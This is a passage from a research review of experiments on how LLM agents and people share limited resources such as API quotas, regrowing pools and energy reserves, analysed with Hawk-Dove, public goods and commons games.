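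Copies of a model also have trouble making different choices when they meet only once. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Chong and colleagues, 2026) paired 16 models with copies of themselves and rewarded each pair for choosing different options, but the copies chose the same one 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) told agents that their counterparts ran the same model. In two-player games that rewarded different choices, several models with up to 12 billion parameters came close to the worst possible result. Not every model has this difficulty, since Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium score in nearly all the two-player games. The researchers left those two out of the games with four to six agents because of the cost. In those larger games, most of the smaller models scored below equilibrium when they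 had to avoid congestion.

Acting alike can also leave capacity unused. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads each day. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of agents on it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average travel time was 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents used the same road and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but agents rarely did.

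The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini did better when it could reason before answering, averaging 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. Groups of 20 people playing the same game averaged about 62 minutes with the warning. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

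Neither road shuts anyone out, so this game is milder than a quota that can be overloaded. But it distinguishes acting alike from greed, because the agents on the crowded road were leaving spare capacity to others and often explained that others would take it. An overloaded quota therefore doesn't show that its users are hawks, since they may have made the same forecast and all requested at the wrong time. Acting alike also makes predictions that treat agents' choices as independent less reliable, including the mixed equilibrium of Hawk-Dove.

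### Bidding for a share

LLM agents look much more cooperative in an experiment on dividing network capacity. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used a mechanism in which each agent submits a bid, pays it, and receives a fraction of the capacity equal to its fraction of all bids. If the whole capacity is worth V to each agent, agent i, which bids x<sub>i</sub>, gets

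$$V\,\frac{x_i}{x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n}-x_i.$$

When two agents bid for a capacity worth V = 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and gets half the capacity, for a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but has a net payoff of 0.9. Agents running Gemini Pro gradually lowered their bids and approached the best joint outcome.

Yao and colleagues helped the agents cooperate by explaining in the prompt that everyone would gain if all bids fell by the same factor. They also advised agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, match an opponent's low bid and punish a high one. When they told agents to consider only the current round, play converged to the equilibrium. When they asked for the highest total over many rounds but left out the advice, agents changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where the agents started. The experiment shows that agents can carry out a cooperative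 strategy, but not that they would invent one under a quota.

The game also removes the main danger of a shared quota, because no combination of bids causes an overload. Capacity is divisible, and the mechanism always allocates all of it. The waste comes from the bids. In a pool worth 60 points, each of four agents in equilibrium would bid 11.25 and keep only 3.75 of its 15-point share. Every agent bids, whereas in Hawk-Dove most members of a large group give up and take nothing.

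Groups of more than two agents cooperated when each could see the others' individual actions, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total was all they needed to work out their own payoffs. Agents sharing an API key usually see only the total. A provider's response can include the number of requests remaining, as Agyemang and colleagues describe, but that number doesn't show which agents used the rest.

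### The missing Hawk-Dove experiment

No published experiment appears to have given LLM agents the multiplayer Hawk-Dove payoffs. Researchers have tested the two-player form of the game, called Chicken, and three-player versions, but testing the prediction about group size requires larger groups. Agyemang and colleagues' overload tests don't provide this evidence either, because their simulated agents made a fixed sequence of calls and never chose how much to request.

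A direct test would only need to replace El Farol's payoffs with Hawk-Dove's and vary the group size. With V = 60 and K = 25, the number of grabbers should stay at about three whether the group has four agents or forty. None of the El Farol experiments above tests the equivalent prediction, because none adds LLM agents while keeping the capacity constant.

The closest payoffs are in *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), a study of simpler learning programs in which two to ten agents competed for one prize. An agent that reached it alone got all of it. If several but not all reached it together, each got a small fixed share, and if all did, nobody got anything. Agents that held back also got nothing, as doves do when a hawk is present, but unlike in Hawk-Dove, losing a contest carried no penalty.

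The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much reward each action brings. Their total rewards were often nearly equal, with fairness scores above 0.9 out of 1. But they took turns less regularly than agents acting at random, by 34% to 74% on one of the study's measures. Comparing only their total rewards would not have revealed this.

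## Experiments in which the pool regrows

In the El Farol experiments, every round starts with the same capacity. Other experiments, including the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, use a pool that regrows, which changes who is harmed by grabbing and when. In Hawk-Dove, the cost K falls immediately, and only on hawks that lose a fight. Overusing a renewable pool may harm nobody at the time, but it later harms every agent that still needs the pool, including those that took too much.

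Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents harvested from a pool, such as the fish in a lake, and what remained doubled each month, up to a limit of 100 units. The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the pool from collapsing for all 12 months in only 53% of runs, and groups overused it more when they couldn't talk. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) largely reproduced these results and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size.

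### How a pool regrows

The standard model of a fishery assumes logistic regrowth. If the pool holds S units and has room for S<sub>max</sub>, it gains

$$r\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{S_{\max}}\right)$$

units per round, where r is the growth rate. An empty pool gains nothing because nothing is left to grow, and a full one gains nothing because it has no room. Regrowth is fastest when the pool is half full. It then equals rS<sub>max</sub>/4, the maximum sustainable yield, which is the most that users can take every round without running the pool down.

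Suppose a pool has room for 60 units, starts at 30 and has a growth rate of 0.611. It gains 9.17 units in the first round, and a group that takes exactly 9.17 every round can go on forever. A group that takes 11 every round empties the pool in the tenth, with a total of 102 units. Its total is higher than the first group's through round 11 and lower after that. If it took only 1 unit in the first round and 11 in each later one, the pool would last until round 15 and yield about 145 units. Leaving 10 more units in the pool at the start would add more than 40 to the total.

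When a depleted pool can regrow, a unit that an agent leaves in it can produce more units, whereas a unit left in a fixed pool goes to another agent or to waste. Restraint in a renewable pool therefore works much like a contribution, because one agent gives something up and everyone shares the increase. Piatti and colleagues call their scenarios "a type of public goods game". The pool is still a commons by Broom and colleagues' test, because a newcomer that takes anything leaves less for the others.

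### Which AI resources regrow

A quota that resets every minute doesn't behave this way, and neither does Anthropic's token bucket. The bucket carries unused allowance forward, but it refills at the same rate however much is left. Once it is full, further restraint wastes allowance.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for agents that work across organisations, gives a shared API credit as an example of a digital commons. Spending a prepaid credit today leaves less for tomorrow, but the credit is replenished only when someone pays. The framework also mentions water in a reservoir, which carries over from one day to the next, and capacity on a transmission line, which is closer to a quota. Logistic regrowth, in which supply depends on how much the users left, suits fish and pasture but has no obvious counterpart in computing.

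### The shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared electricity reserve with logistic regrowth. Each agent has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus power by day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can put the surplus in its own battery or give it to the reserve. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. Its battery then supplies what it can, and the agent may request the rest from the reserve. In a typical round, an agent that stores all its surplus and switches nothing off needs 2.75 kWh from the reserve, so four such agents need 11 kWh.

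The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30. If the agents request more than it contains, each gets the same fraction of its request, and expensive grid power covers the rest. Heavy use gradually reduces the reserve's capacity.

The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running until the run ended. They warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone, but did not ask agents to preserve it. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's choices, and didn't know that a run had 24 rounds. The researchers varied scarcity by changing only the growth rate, and did ten runs for each model and condition. They measured the reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level.

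| Peak regrowth per round | Group's need relative to peak | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when peak regrowth covered the group's need and overdrew it otherwise. At the highest scarcity, requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth, and 29 of the 30 runs ended with an essentially empty reserve. As a result, at least 93% of the agents' grid power came in the second half of the run. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap to 0.102 but made no significant difference to the other two models.

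The agents could have avoided this. At the highest scarcity, the group needed 1.83 kWh a round more than the reserve could replace, so the four agents could have closed the gap by each switching off less than half a kilowatt-hour of flexible demand a round. The researchers also calculated the best single policy for all four agents to follow, and it kept the reserve at least half full in every condition in the table.

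### Impatience, need or grabbing

A second calculation assumed that each agent selfishly maximised its own service. The result depended on how much weight the agents gave to later rounds. If each round counted 95% as much as the one before, they preserved the reserve. At 90%, they depleted it, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions, almost the same as Grok's. The difference between the two rates compounds, so service ten rounds ahead counts for 60% of its present value at 95% but only 35% at 90%.

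Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers and that self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. They write that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern, and they don't claim that the models discount the future internally.

Grok's results also fit an even simpler rule, in which every agent stores all its surplus and requests everything it still needs, however much the reserve holds. Because the batteries start partly charged, the group needs 1 kWh from the reserve on the first night and 11 kWh on each later night. Under the study's rules, requests would then average 1.11 times peak regrowth over the first 12 rounds at the highest scarcity, which is exactly Grok's figure. The reserve gaps would be about 0.36 and 0.58, matching those of both Grok and the impatient benchmark.

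The same rule leaves the reserve intact when peak regrowth covers the need, so the reserve's survival then isn't evidence of restraint. Grok's agents may not have responded to scarcity at all. GPT's requests were slightly lower, at 1.04 times peak regrowth, and its smaller gaps suggest some restraint. Gemini's requests were 1.48 times peak regrowth, more than the group's 11 kWh. That is possible only if its agents didn't store all their surplus in their own batteries, for instance if they gave some to the reserve and asked for it back at night.

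Hawk-Dove fits this behaviour poorly. A hawk tries to take the whole pool, but these agents could ask for no more than their own unmet need. The reserve divided any shortage in proportion to requests, so no agent could win a fight for the pool or be penalised for losing one. Hawk-Dove also predicts fewer hawks when the prize shrinks relative to the harm from fighting, but Grok's agents apparently asked for their full need at both levels of scarcity.

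As in Hawk-Dove, a dove may still gain nothing by leaving the pool to hawks. A patient agent that expects others to take whatever it leaves has a reason to take it first. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, observed this in a simulated orchard where a picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Every team of five eventually stripped the orchard, but a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents made it last much longer than the other teams did by waiting for regrowth. From the third of five trials, nearly all of these agents noted that holding back gained them nothing because others took the apples. When one Claude agent joined four agents running other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard emptied as fast as it did for those models' own teams. "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile," it noted. Pre-emption explains this agent's behaviour better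 than ignorance or impatience does, because the agent understood regrowth and had a reason to wait.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) reran GovSim without communication and also blamed pre-emption for its failures. With a standard prompt, groups running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lasted on average 27% of the 12 rounds. With three prompts that made agents predict one another, groups lasted between 16% and 47% of the rounds, so prediction helped in two cases and hurt in one. Groups lasted 85% of the rounds with a prompt that led each agent to work out a division of the harvest and take the share that matched its label. The model could evidently preserve the pool once its copies had a common way to divide the harvest.

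### When one agent can take the rest

Agents in these studies have equal rights to the pool. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compares equal and unequal rights. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. In the equal version, each can take up to $30 a round. In the unequal version, three "peasants" choose first, then a "king" sees what they took and may take everything that remains.

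Within one round, this is the linear public goods game. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, while $3 left in the pool is worth 75 cents to each of the four agents. Leaving $3 in the pool therefore costs the agent $1 (K = 1) and produces $3 for the group (V = 3). Since V/K is below the group size of four, an agent that ignores future rounds does best to take as much as it can.

Among equals, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool in all five runs. With a king, only GPT-4o still did; o3 preserved it in two runs, and the other four models never did. The GPT-4o-mini king took 96% of what the peasants left and destroyed the pool in the first round. Across 11 models, a king reduced the survival rate by 73% on average, compared with 35% for a "boss" who also chose last but could take no more than $30. The unlimited right to take therefore did more harm than the advantage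 of moving last. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models, their behaviour hardly changed.

The same model played every role, so the right to take the remainder was enough to turn agents that shared among equals into grabbers. A king who takes too much destroys the future supply, including its own, whereas a lone hawk wastes nothing. The weaker agents also differed from doves, which flee. Peasants running GPT-5 took more than a sustainable share in 64% of their choices under a king, compared with 8% under a boss. Borah interprets their stated reasoning as showing that they considered cooperation futile under an unconstrained king.

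### Shared rules and imitation

Groups can also develop restraint by making their own rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents harvested from a pool with logistic regrowth and had to learn from experience how their choices affected their payoffs. They could punish one another, see how their peers were doing, and propose and vote on a rule for the group. In tests of three models over at most 50 rounds, groups with neither peer information nor a vote lasted 16 rounds on average. Peer information alone raised this to 18, and the vote alone to 27.

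Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents with peer information imitated short-term winners. An agent that overharvests looks successful until the pool fails, so imitation can spread overharvesting. The benefit of voting depended on the model. With the vote alone, groups running GPT-4o lasted 17 rounds, while those running DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B lasted an average of 32.

Each agent had to consume a certain amount every round. When the pool regrew quickly, some groups that began with altruistic norms harvested too little and starved.

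### From a renewable pool to a fixed one

The last round of a renewable game resembles a fixed quota because nobody benefits from regrowth after it. Borah's agents knew how many rounds remained. In runs where the pool survived to the end, kings running GPT-4o and o3 took little at first and a large share in the final round. Under a boss, workers running GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not take more than a sustainable share until round 12. These agents apparently held back to protect future growth. A quota that resets every minute has no such growth, so the same models may show less restraint under it. The comparison isn't exact, since agents under a quota meet again the next minute.

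Impatience matters less when supply always returns in full, because in any one minute a patient agent gains as much by grabbing as an impatient one. Patience can make a difference only through how the others respond later. We therefore can't infer from the energy study whether its models would share a fixed quota. Neither that study nor Borah's experiment penalizes the loser of a fight, and both always use four agents, so neither tests Hawk-Dove's predictions about K and group size.

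The finding that agents do better with a common way to divide the pool seems more likely to carry over to a fixed quota, which is easier to divide. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of their prompt about whether agents' claims overlapped, the agents divided the pool's full capacity instead of the amount it could replace, and average survival fell from 85% to 58% of the rounds. With a quota that resets every minute, dividing the full capacity would have been correct.

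## Experiments that put the same models in contribution and extraction games

Experiments with renewable pools can't settle whether the public goods game describes taking as well as giving, because a per-minute quota doesn't regrow. Testing the same AI models in both contribution and extraction games is more informative. If contributing more and taking less come from the same habit, the models that contribute most should also take least. If they don't, a public goods experiment is a poor guide to behaviour under a quota.

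### Three games for one set of models

In Willis and colleagues' example of a rate-limited API, each assistant works for a different user and can either use the API aggressively or hold back to keep it available. If too many use it aggressively, throttling slows the service for everyone. The assistants don't know one another and can't negotiate.

The experiment used three standard games of 20 rounds each. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then translated it into code. The instructions asked for either a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or a selfish one. The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, game and attitude (collective or selfish), which let them run groups of up to 256 agents without calling a model in every round. A strategy could react to how many other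 agents had cooperated so far, but not to which ones.

The payoffs per round are as follows, where n is the number of agents in the group, c is the number who cooperate, and S is the current stock of the common pool.

| Game | A cooperator gets | A defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 2c/n | 2c/n + 1 |
| Collective risk | 2 if c is at least n/2, otherwise 0 | 3 if c is at least n/2, otherwise 1 |
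| Common pool | S/2n | S/n |

The first is the linear public goods game with V = 2 and K = 1. In the second, half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, and any further contributions achieve nothing. The common pool starts full at four units per agent. If everyone holds back, the group takes half the stock and the other half regrows to the full amount. If everyone takes intensively, nothing is left to regrow and the pool stays empty for the rest of the game.

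### Whether contributors also hold back

Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against all possible histories of a seven-round game with four players, and recorded how often it cooperated.

| Model | Instructions | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
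| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |

With collective instructions, Gemini is the least cooperative model in all three games, so contributing predicts restraint to some extent. With selfish instructions, the models' order in the public goods game is reversed in the common pool. Gemini contributes the most but holds back the least, and Claude does the opposite. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and these averages include many histories that would rarely occur in play, but the results don't support the idea that a selfish agent's contributions predict how much it will take.

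The models also interpreted the word "collective" differently across games. In the common pool, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". This happened only in that game. Willis and colleagues' inspection of the code suggests that common-pool strategies depend mainly on the remaining stock, whereas public goods strategies can depend only on the other players' choices.

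When the strategies played against one another, Gemini's results depended on group size as well. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini strategies did well even when all were selfish, mostly because they often cooperated in the first round. In the common pool, they did well in groups of four whatever their instructions. In groups of 64, even all-collective Gemini groups achieved only 50% of the possible welfare, where 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% is the highest. Collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well in the common pool at every size.

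*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared many more models, 41 with openly available weights, in six games. Ten agents, in two groups of five, played five rounds. In the common-pool game, each agent could take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and the experimenters tripled whatever remained and divided it equally. A unit taken is worth 1 to the taker, while a unit left behind is worth 0.3 to each of the ten agents. If we count a unit left behind as a contribution, this is exactly the linear public goods game with V = 3 and K = 1, so the common-pool game tests production even though it describes the choice as taking.

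It can therefore help answer the question Dawes left open, whether behaviour stays the same under both descriptions. Play was close to the best outcome for the group in 0.5% of cases in the common-pool game and 2.4% in the public goods game. On a scale from 0 (best for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), play in the common pool was about 0.10 closer to the selfish end, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. Part of this difference may come from the payoffs, since each unit of restraint in the common pool reduced an agent's payoff by 0.7, while each unit contributed to its own group's pot reduced it by 0.6.

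Group size had no credible effect in that study, although the public goods model predicts that larger groups contribute less. Kumar and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow range of sizes. The estimate also pools all six games, so opposite effects in different games could cancel out.

The same models then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games predicted the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports, even after controls for general ability. Kumar and colleagues' main examples are a game in which the lowest effort determines everyone's payoff and one in which a single poor contribution can ruin the team's output. Those games reward agents for doing their part of a joint task, which resembles writing the report more than dividing the budget. The result therefore supports using games to screen models, but it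 does not show that restraint in a commons game carries over to a real quota.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 models on 24 games, including a public goods game and a renewable common pool. Across the models, the behaviour scores for these two games have a correlation of 0.83, calculated from the published table. The common-pool scores correlate even more strongly, at 0.89, with scores for a simplified form of poker, in which the players' interests are directly opposed. Some models evidently score well on almost everything in the benchmark. The correlation between giving and restraint may reflect that general difference rather than a single cooperative habit, and 11 models are too few to separate the two explanations.

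### Larger groups and selfish strategies

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant and copied more successful peers. The assistants played in random groups of either four or 64. The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
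|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In all three games, the larger groups ended with mostly selfish assistants and low welfare. In the common pool, the average agent earned about 39 units over the 20 rounds in groups of four and about 10 in groups of 64, out of a possible 42. The 23% for collective risk is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. That score is above zero because the lowest possible total comes from groups that fall one contributor short and waste everything the others contributed.

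The favoured model depended on the game. In groups of 64, selfish GPT strategies made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. In the common pool game, selfish Claude strategies were the most common at 38%, even though they had held back more than the other two models' selfish strategies in the four-player tests.

The Hawk-Dove model predicts that larger communities favour doves because grabbers impose a cost on one another. The common-pool game has no such cost. An agent that takes intensively gets twice as much as one that holds back, however many others also take intensively. These results therefore do not contradict the prediction, although they seem to at first.

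Taking intensively is more tempting in a large group because the whole group shares the harm from lower regrowth. Suppose one agent takes intensively in all 20 rounds while the others always hold back. Under the game's rules, in a group of four it would soon deplete the stock and earn about 46 units, compared with 40 if it had also held back. In a group of 64, it would barely affect the stock and would earn about 79. Larger groups also make free-riding more tempting in the public goods game, where it gains half a unit per round in a group of four and almost a whole unit in a group of 64.

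Two other assumptions differ. Willis and colleagues' pool grows in proportion to the group, and large communities have no advantage in Hawk-Dove when the pool grows but the loss from a fight doesn't. They also reshuffle the groups, whereas Pires and Broom's communities are almost isolated. Reshuffling alone wouldn't reverse the Hawk-Dove result, since Chen and colleagues found that doves became more common in larger groups even when the groups formed at random.

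Willis and colleagues suggest that collective users survive in small groups because some of those groups happen to contain only collective assistants and do very well. If half the users are collective, this happens in one in 16 random groups of four, and practically never in a group of 64. But the results hardly changed when each assistant played 16 games per generation instead of four, which casts some doubt on this explanation, since lucky groupings should have mattered less with more games. The weaker temptation in small groups may be enough to explain why collective users survive there. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of collective users, though larger groups still did worse than smaller ones.

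The API in Willis and colleagues' example would probably behave like their games if the slowdown affects everyone equally. It would then match Dawes's taking game, which is equivalent to a public goods game. The prediction changes if aggressive assistants mainly slow down or crash one another. Simulating that would require a different payoff rule, with a penalty that applies only to aggressive assistants and rises with their number.

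### Chicken and Snowdrift

In Xie and colleagues' version of Chicken, the two-player Hawk-Dove game, the resource is worth 4 and two hawks lose 2 each, so in the mixed equilibrium each player plays hawk half the time. But the benchmark deducts points for playing hawk and awards them for playing dove. A model that interprets the payoffs correctly and plays hawk half the time therefore scores worse on these measures than one that always plays dove, so a high score isn't evidence that a model understands the game.

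*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison. Its agents ran LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model, were each assigned one of 16 personality types, and played 20-round games in pairs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose opponent defects gets 1 by defecting too and 0 by cooperating. Snowdrift swaps these two payoffs and keeps everything else the same. In a single round, defecting always earns an agent more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while in the mixed equilibrium of Snowdrift agents cooperate a third of the time.

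The agents cooperated in 49% of their choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 53% in Snowdrift, and 53% in Stag Hunt, where the best reply is to do whatever the other player does. Personality had a far larger effect than the choice of game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents described as guided by feeling cooperated 76% of the time, and those described as guided by thinking 22%. When Qiu removed the record of earlier rounds, overall cooperation stayed at 49%. Agents without any personality cooperated only 7% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the descriptions may have masked a response to the payoffs that the model would have shown without them. Qiu did not report Snowdrift results for agents without personalities.

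Tests with three players are rarer. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) included three-player Chicken in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, but each agent chose separately how to treat each opponent, so the game was a set of two-player contests. They also measured changes in the models' stated traits instead of how often the models played hawk.

### Contributions that ignore the stakes

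Both theories' predictions depend on agents responding to V and K, so they are much weaker if models follow a default, such as contributing an equal share. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026), from the same group as the three-agent public goods study, tested this by changing only the stakes of a game. Six agents started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their total contributions fell short of 120, all six lost their remaining units with probability p.

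If every agent contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 36 on average when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 units when it is above. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk level, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed much more. When people played the same game in an earlier experiment, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

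Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, when a contribution helps nobody. Extreme caution might explain contributions at low risk, but at zero risk there is nothing to insure against. Huynh and colleagues then replaced the moral language in the prompt with neutral wording, which made little difference on its own. They also added a statement that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions per agent.

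| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

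Stating the goal stopped Claude and Gemini from paying when they had nothing to gain, but they still contributed about as much at a 10% risk as at a 90% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Bad arithmetic doesn't always explain the models' choices. In separate calls, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when asked whether paying or keeping would earn more, and they changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions in the game barely changed.

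The models responded to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted players. Three types of scripted player always contributed a fixed amount. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half if the models had always chosen the best reply. Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. Qwen and Grok often kept contributing after the target was out of reach or already met, though some of this may be miscounting because the prompt didn't show a running total. The models played 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 an equal share happened to be the best choice.

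Models that write a strategy in advance may take more account of the payoffs. Willis and colleagues print six public goods strategies, the most typical one for each model and attitude, and three of these use the multiplier in their decisions. Gemini's collective strategy always defects if a contribution doesn't grow. In most cases it also requires a minimum number of other contributors, which it calculates from the multiplier and the group size. The other three strategies react only to the round number and to how many players have cooperated. The experiment kept the multiplier fixed, so it doesn't show how much these calculations would affect play.

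If agents have strong defaults, doubling V or softening K would have little short-run effect on how they divide a shared quota, but one sentence in the instructions may change a lot. Mori and Johnson's cautious and optimistic agents fit this pattern, as does the energy-reserve study, in which one model's requests matched a rule of asking for everything it still needed. None of these defaults is specifically a habit of contributing or grabbing. An agent may contribute an equal share when a prompt mentions a target and request its full need when a prompt mentions supply.

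Defaults are less of a problem for the evolutionary versions of the two models, which don't require agents to calculate. In those versions, payoffs matter only because they determine which strategies spread, for instance when operators replace poorly performing agents.

Huynh and colleagues simulated such selection among their five models. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, the model that contributes least always earns more than the others, even if it causes the group to fail. Selection therefore favoured Qwen, which tended to skip the last payment. At 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games under selection, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which paid exactly an equal share. The favoured model changed at a population of only seven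 or eight, but this depended on fairly strong selection and on which models were available.

This result is compatible with Willis and colleagues' finding that selfish strategies win in large groups. Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept six agents in each group, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups and kept the population at 512. Both results fit the public goods theory, in which contributors do better with more groups and worse with larger ones.

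## Experiments with people: giving, taking and fighting over a share

Dawes proved that some giving games and taking games have identical payoffs, but left open whether people play them the same way. Experimenters have since tested this by changing how they describe a game while keeping the monetary payoffs the same. Others have changed the payoffs so that players compete for shares of the resource.

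### One set of payoffs, two descriptions

People contribute far more in public goods experiments than theory predicts, yet in experiments on markets and shared resources they behave almost as selfishly as it predicts. Andreoni (1994), in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, tested whether the way the game is described explains part of this difference. Eighty students, in groups of five, each divided 60 tokens a round between a private account, where a token earned its owner one cent, and a group account, where it earned every member half a cent. V/K is therefore 2.5, and a selfish player contributes nothing. Half the students read that each token in the group account would benefit everyone. The other half read that each token in the private account would cost every other member half a cent. They also received 120 cents a round automatically, which made the payoffs the same in both versions.

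Over ten rounds, the students who read about benefits contributed 34% of their tokens, and those who read about harm contributed 16%. In the last round the figures were 21% and 1%. All but one of the 80 students correctly answered questions about which choices would earn them the most, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Andreoni concludes that people enjoy doing good more than avoiding harm. A follow-up by Park, *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle* (2000), found that the harm wording mainly affected people with an individualistic outlook and made little difference to cooperative ones.

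Andreoni's students divided tokens between the same two accounts in both conditions. *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017) also changed where the tokens started. In the giving version, each of four players held 20 tokens and could contribute them to an empty pool. In the taking version, the pool held 80 tokens and each player could withdraw up to 20. A token outside the pool was worth 1 to its owner and a token in the pool was worth 0.4 to each player, so earnings depended only on where the tokens ended up. *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022) repeated the single-decision version online with 704 people. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021) used a similar game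 with 3,653 people.

The table shows the average share of tokens that ended up benefiting the group.

| Experiment | Giving, or benefit wording | Taking, or harm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni, ten rounds | 34% | 16% |
| Gächter and colleagues 2017, one decision | 41% | 30% |
| Gächter and colleagues 2017, 27 rounds in fixed groups | 21% | 13% |
| The same, with punishment | 55% | 54% |
| Gächter and colleagues 2022, one decision online | 52% | 39% |
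| Isler and colleagues, one decision, no time limit | 66% | 61% |

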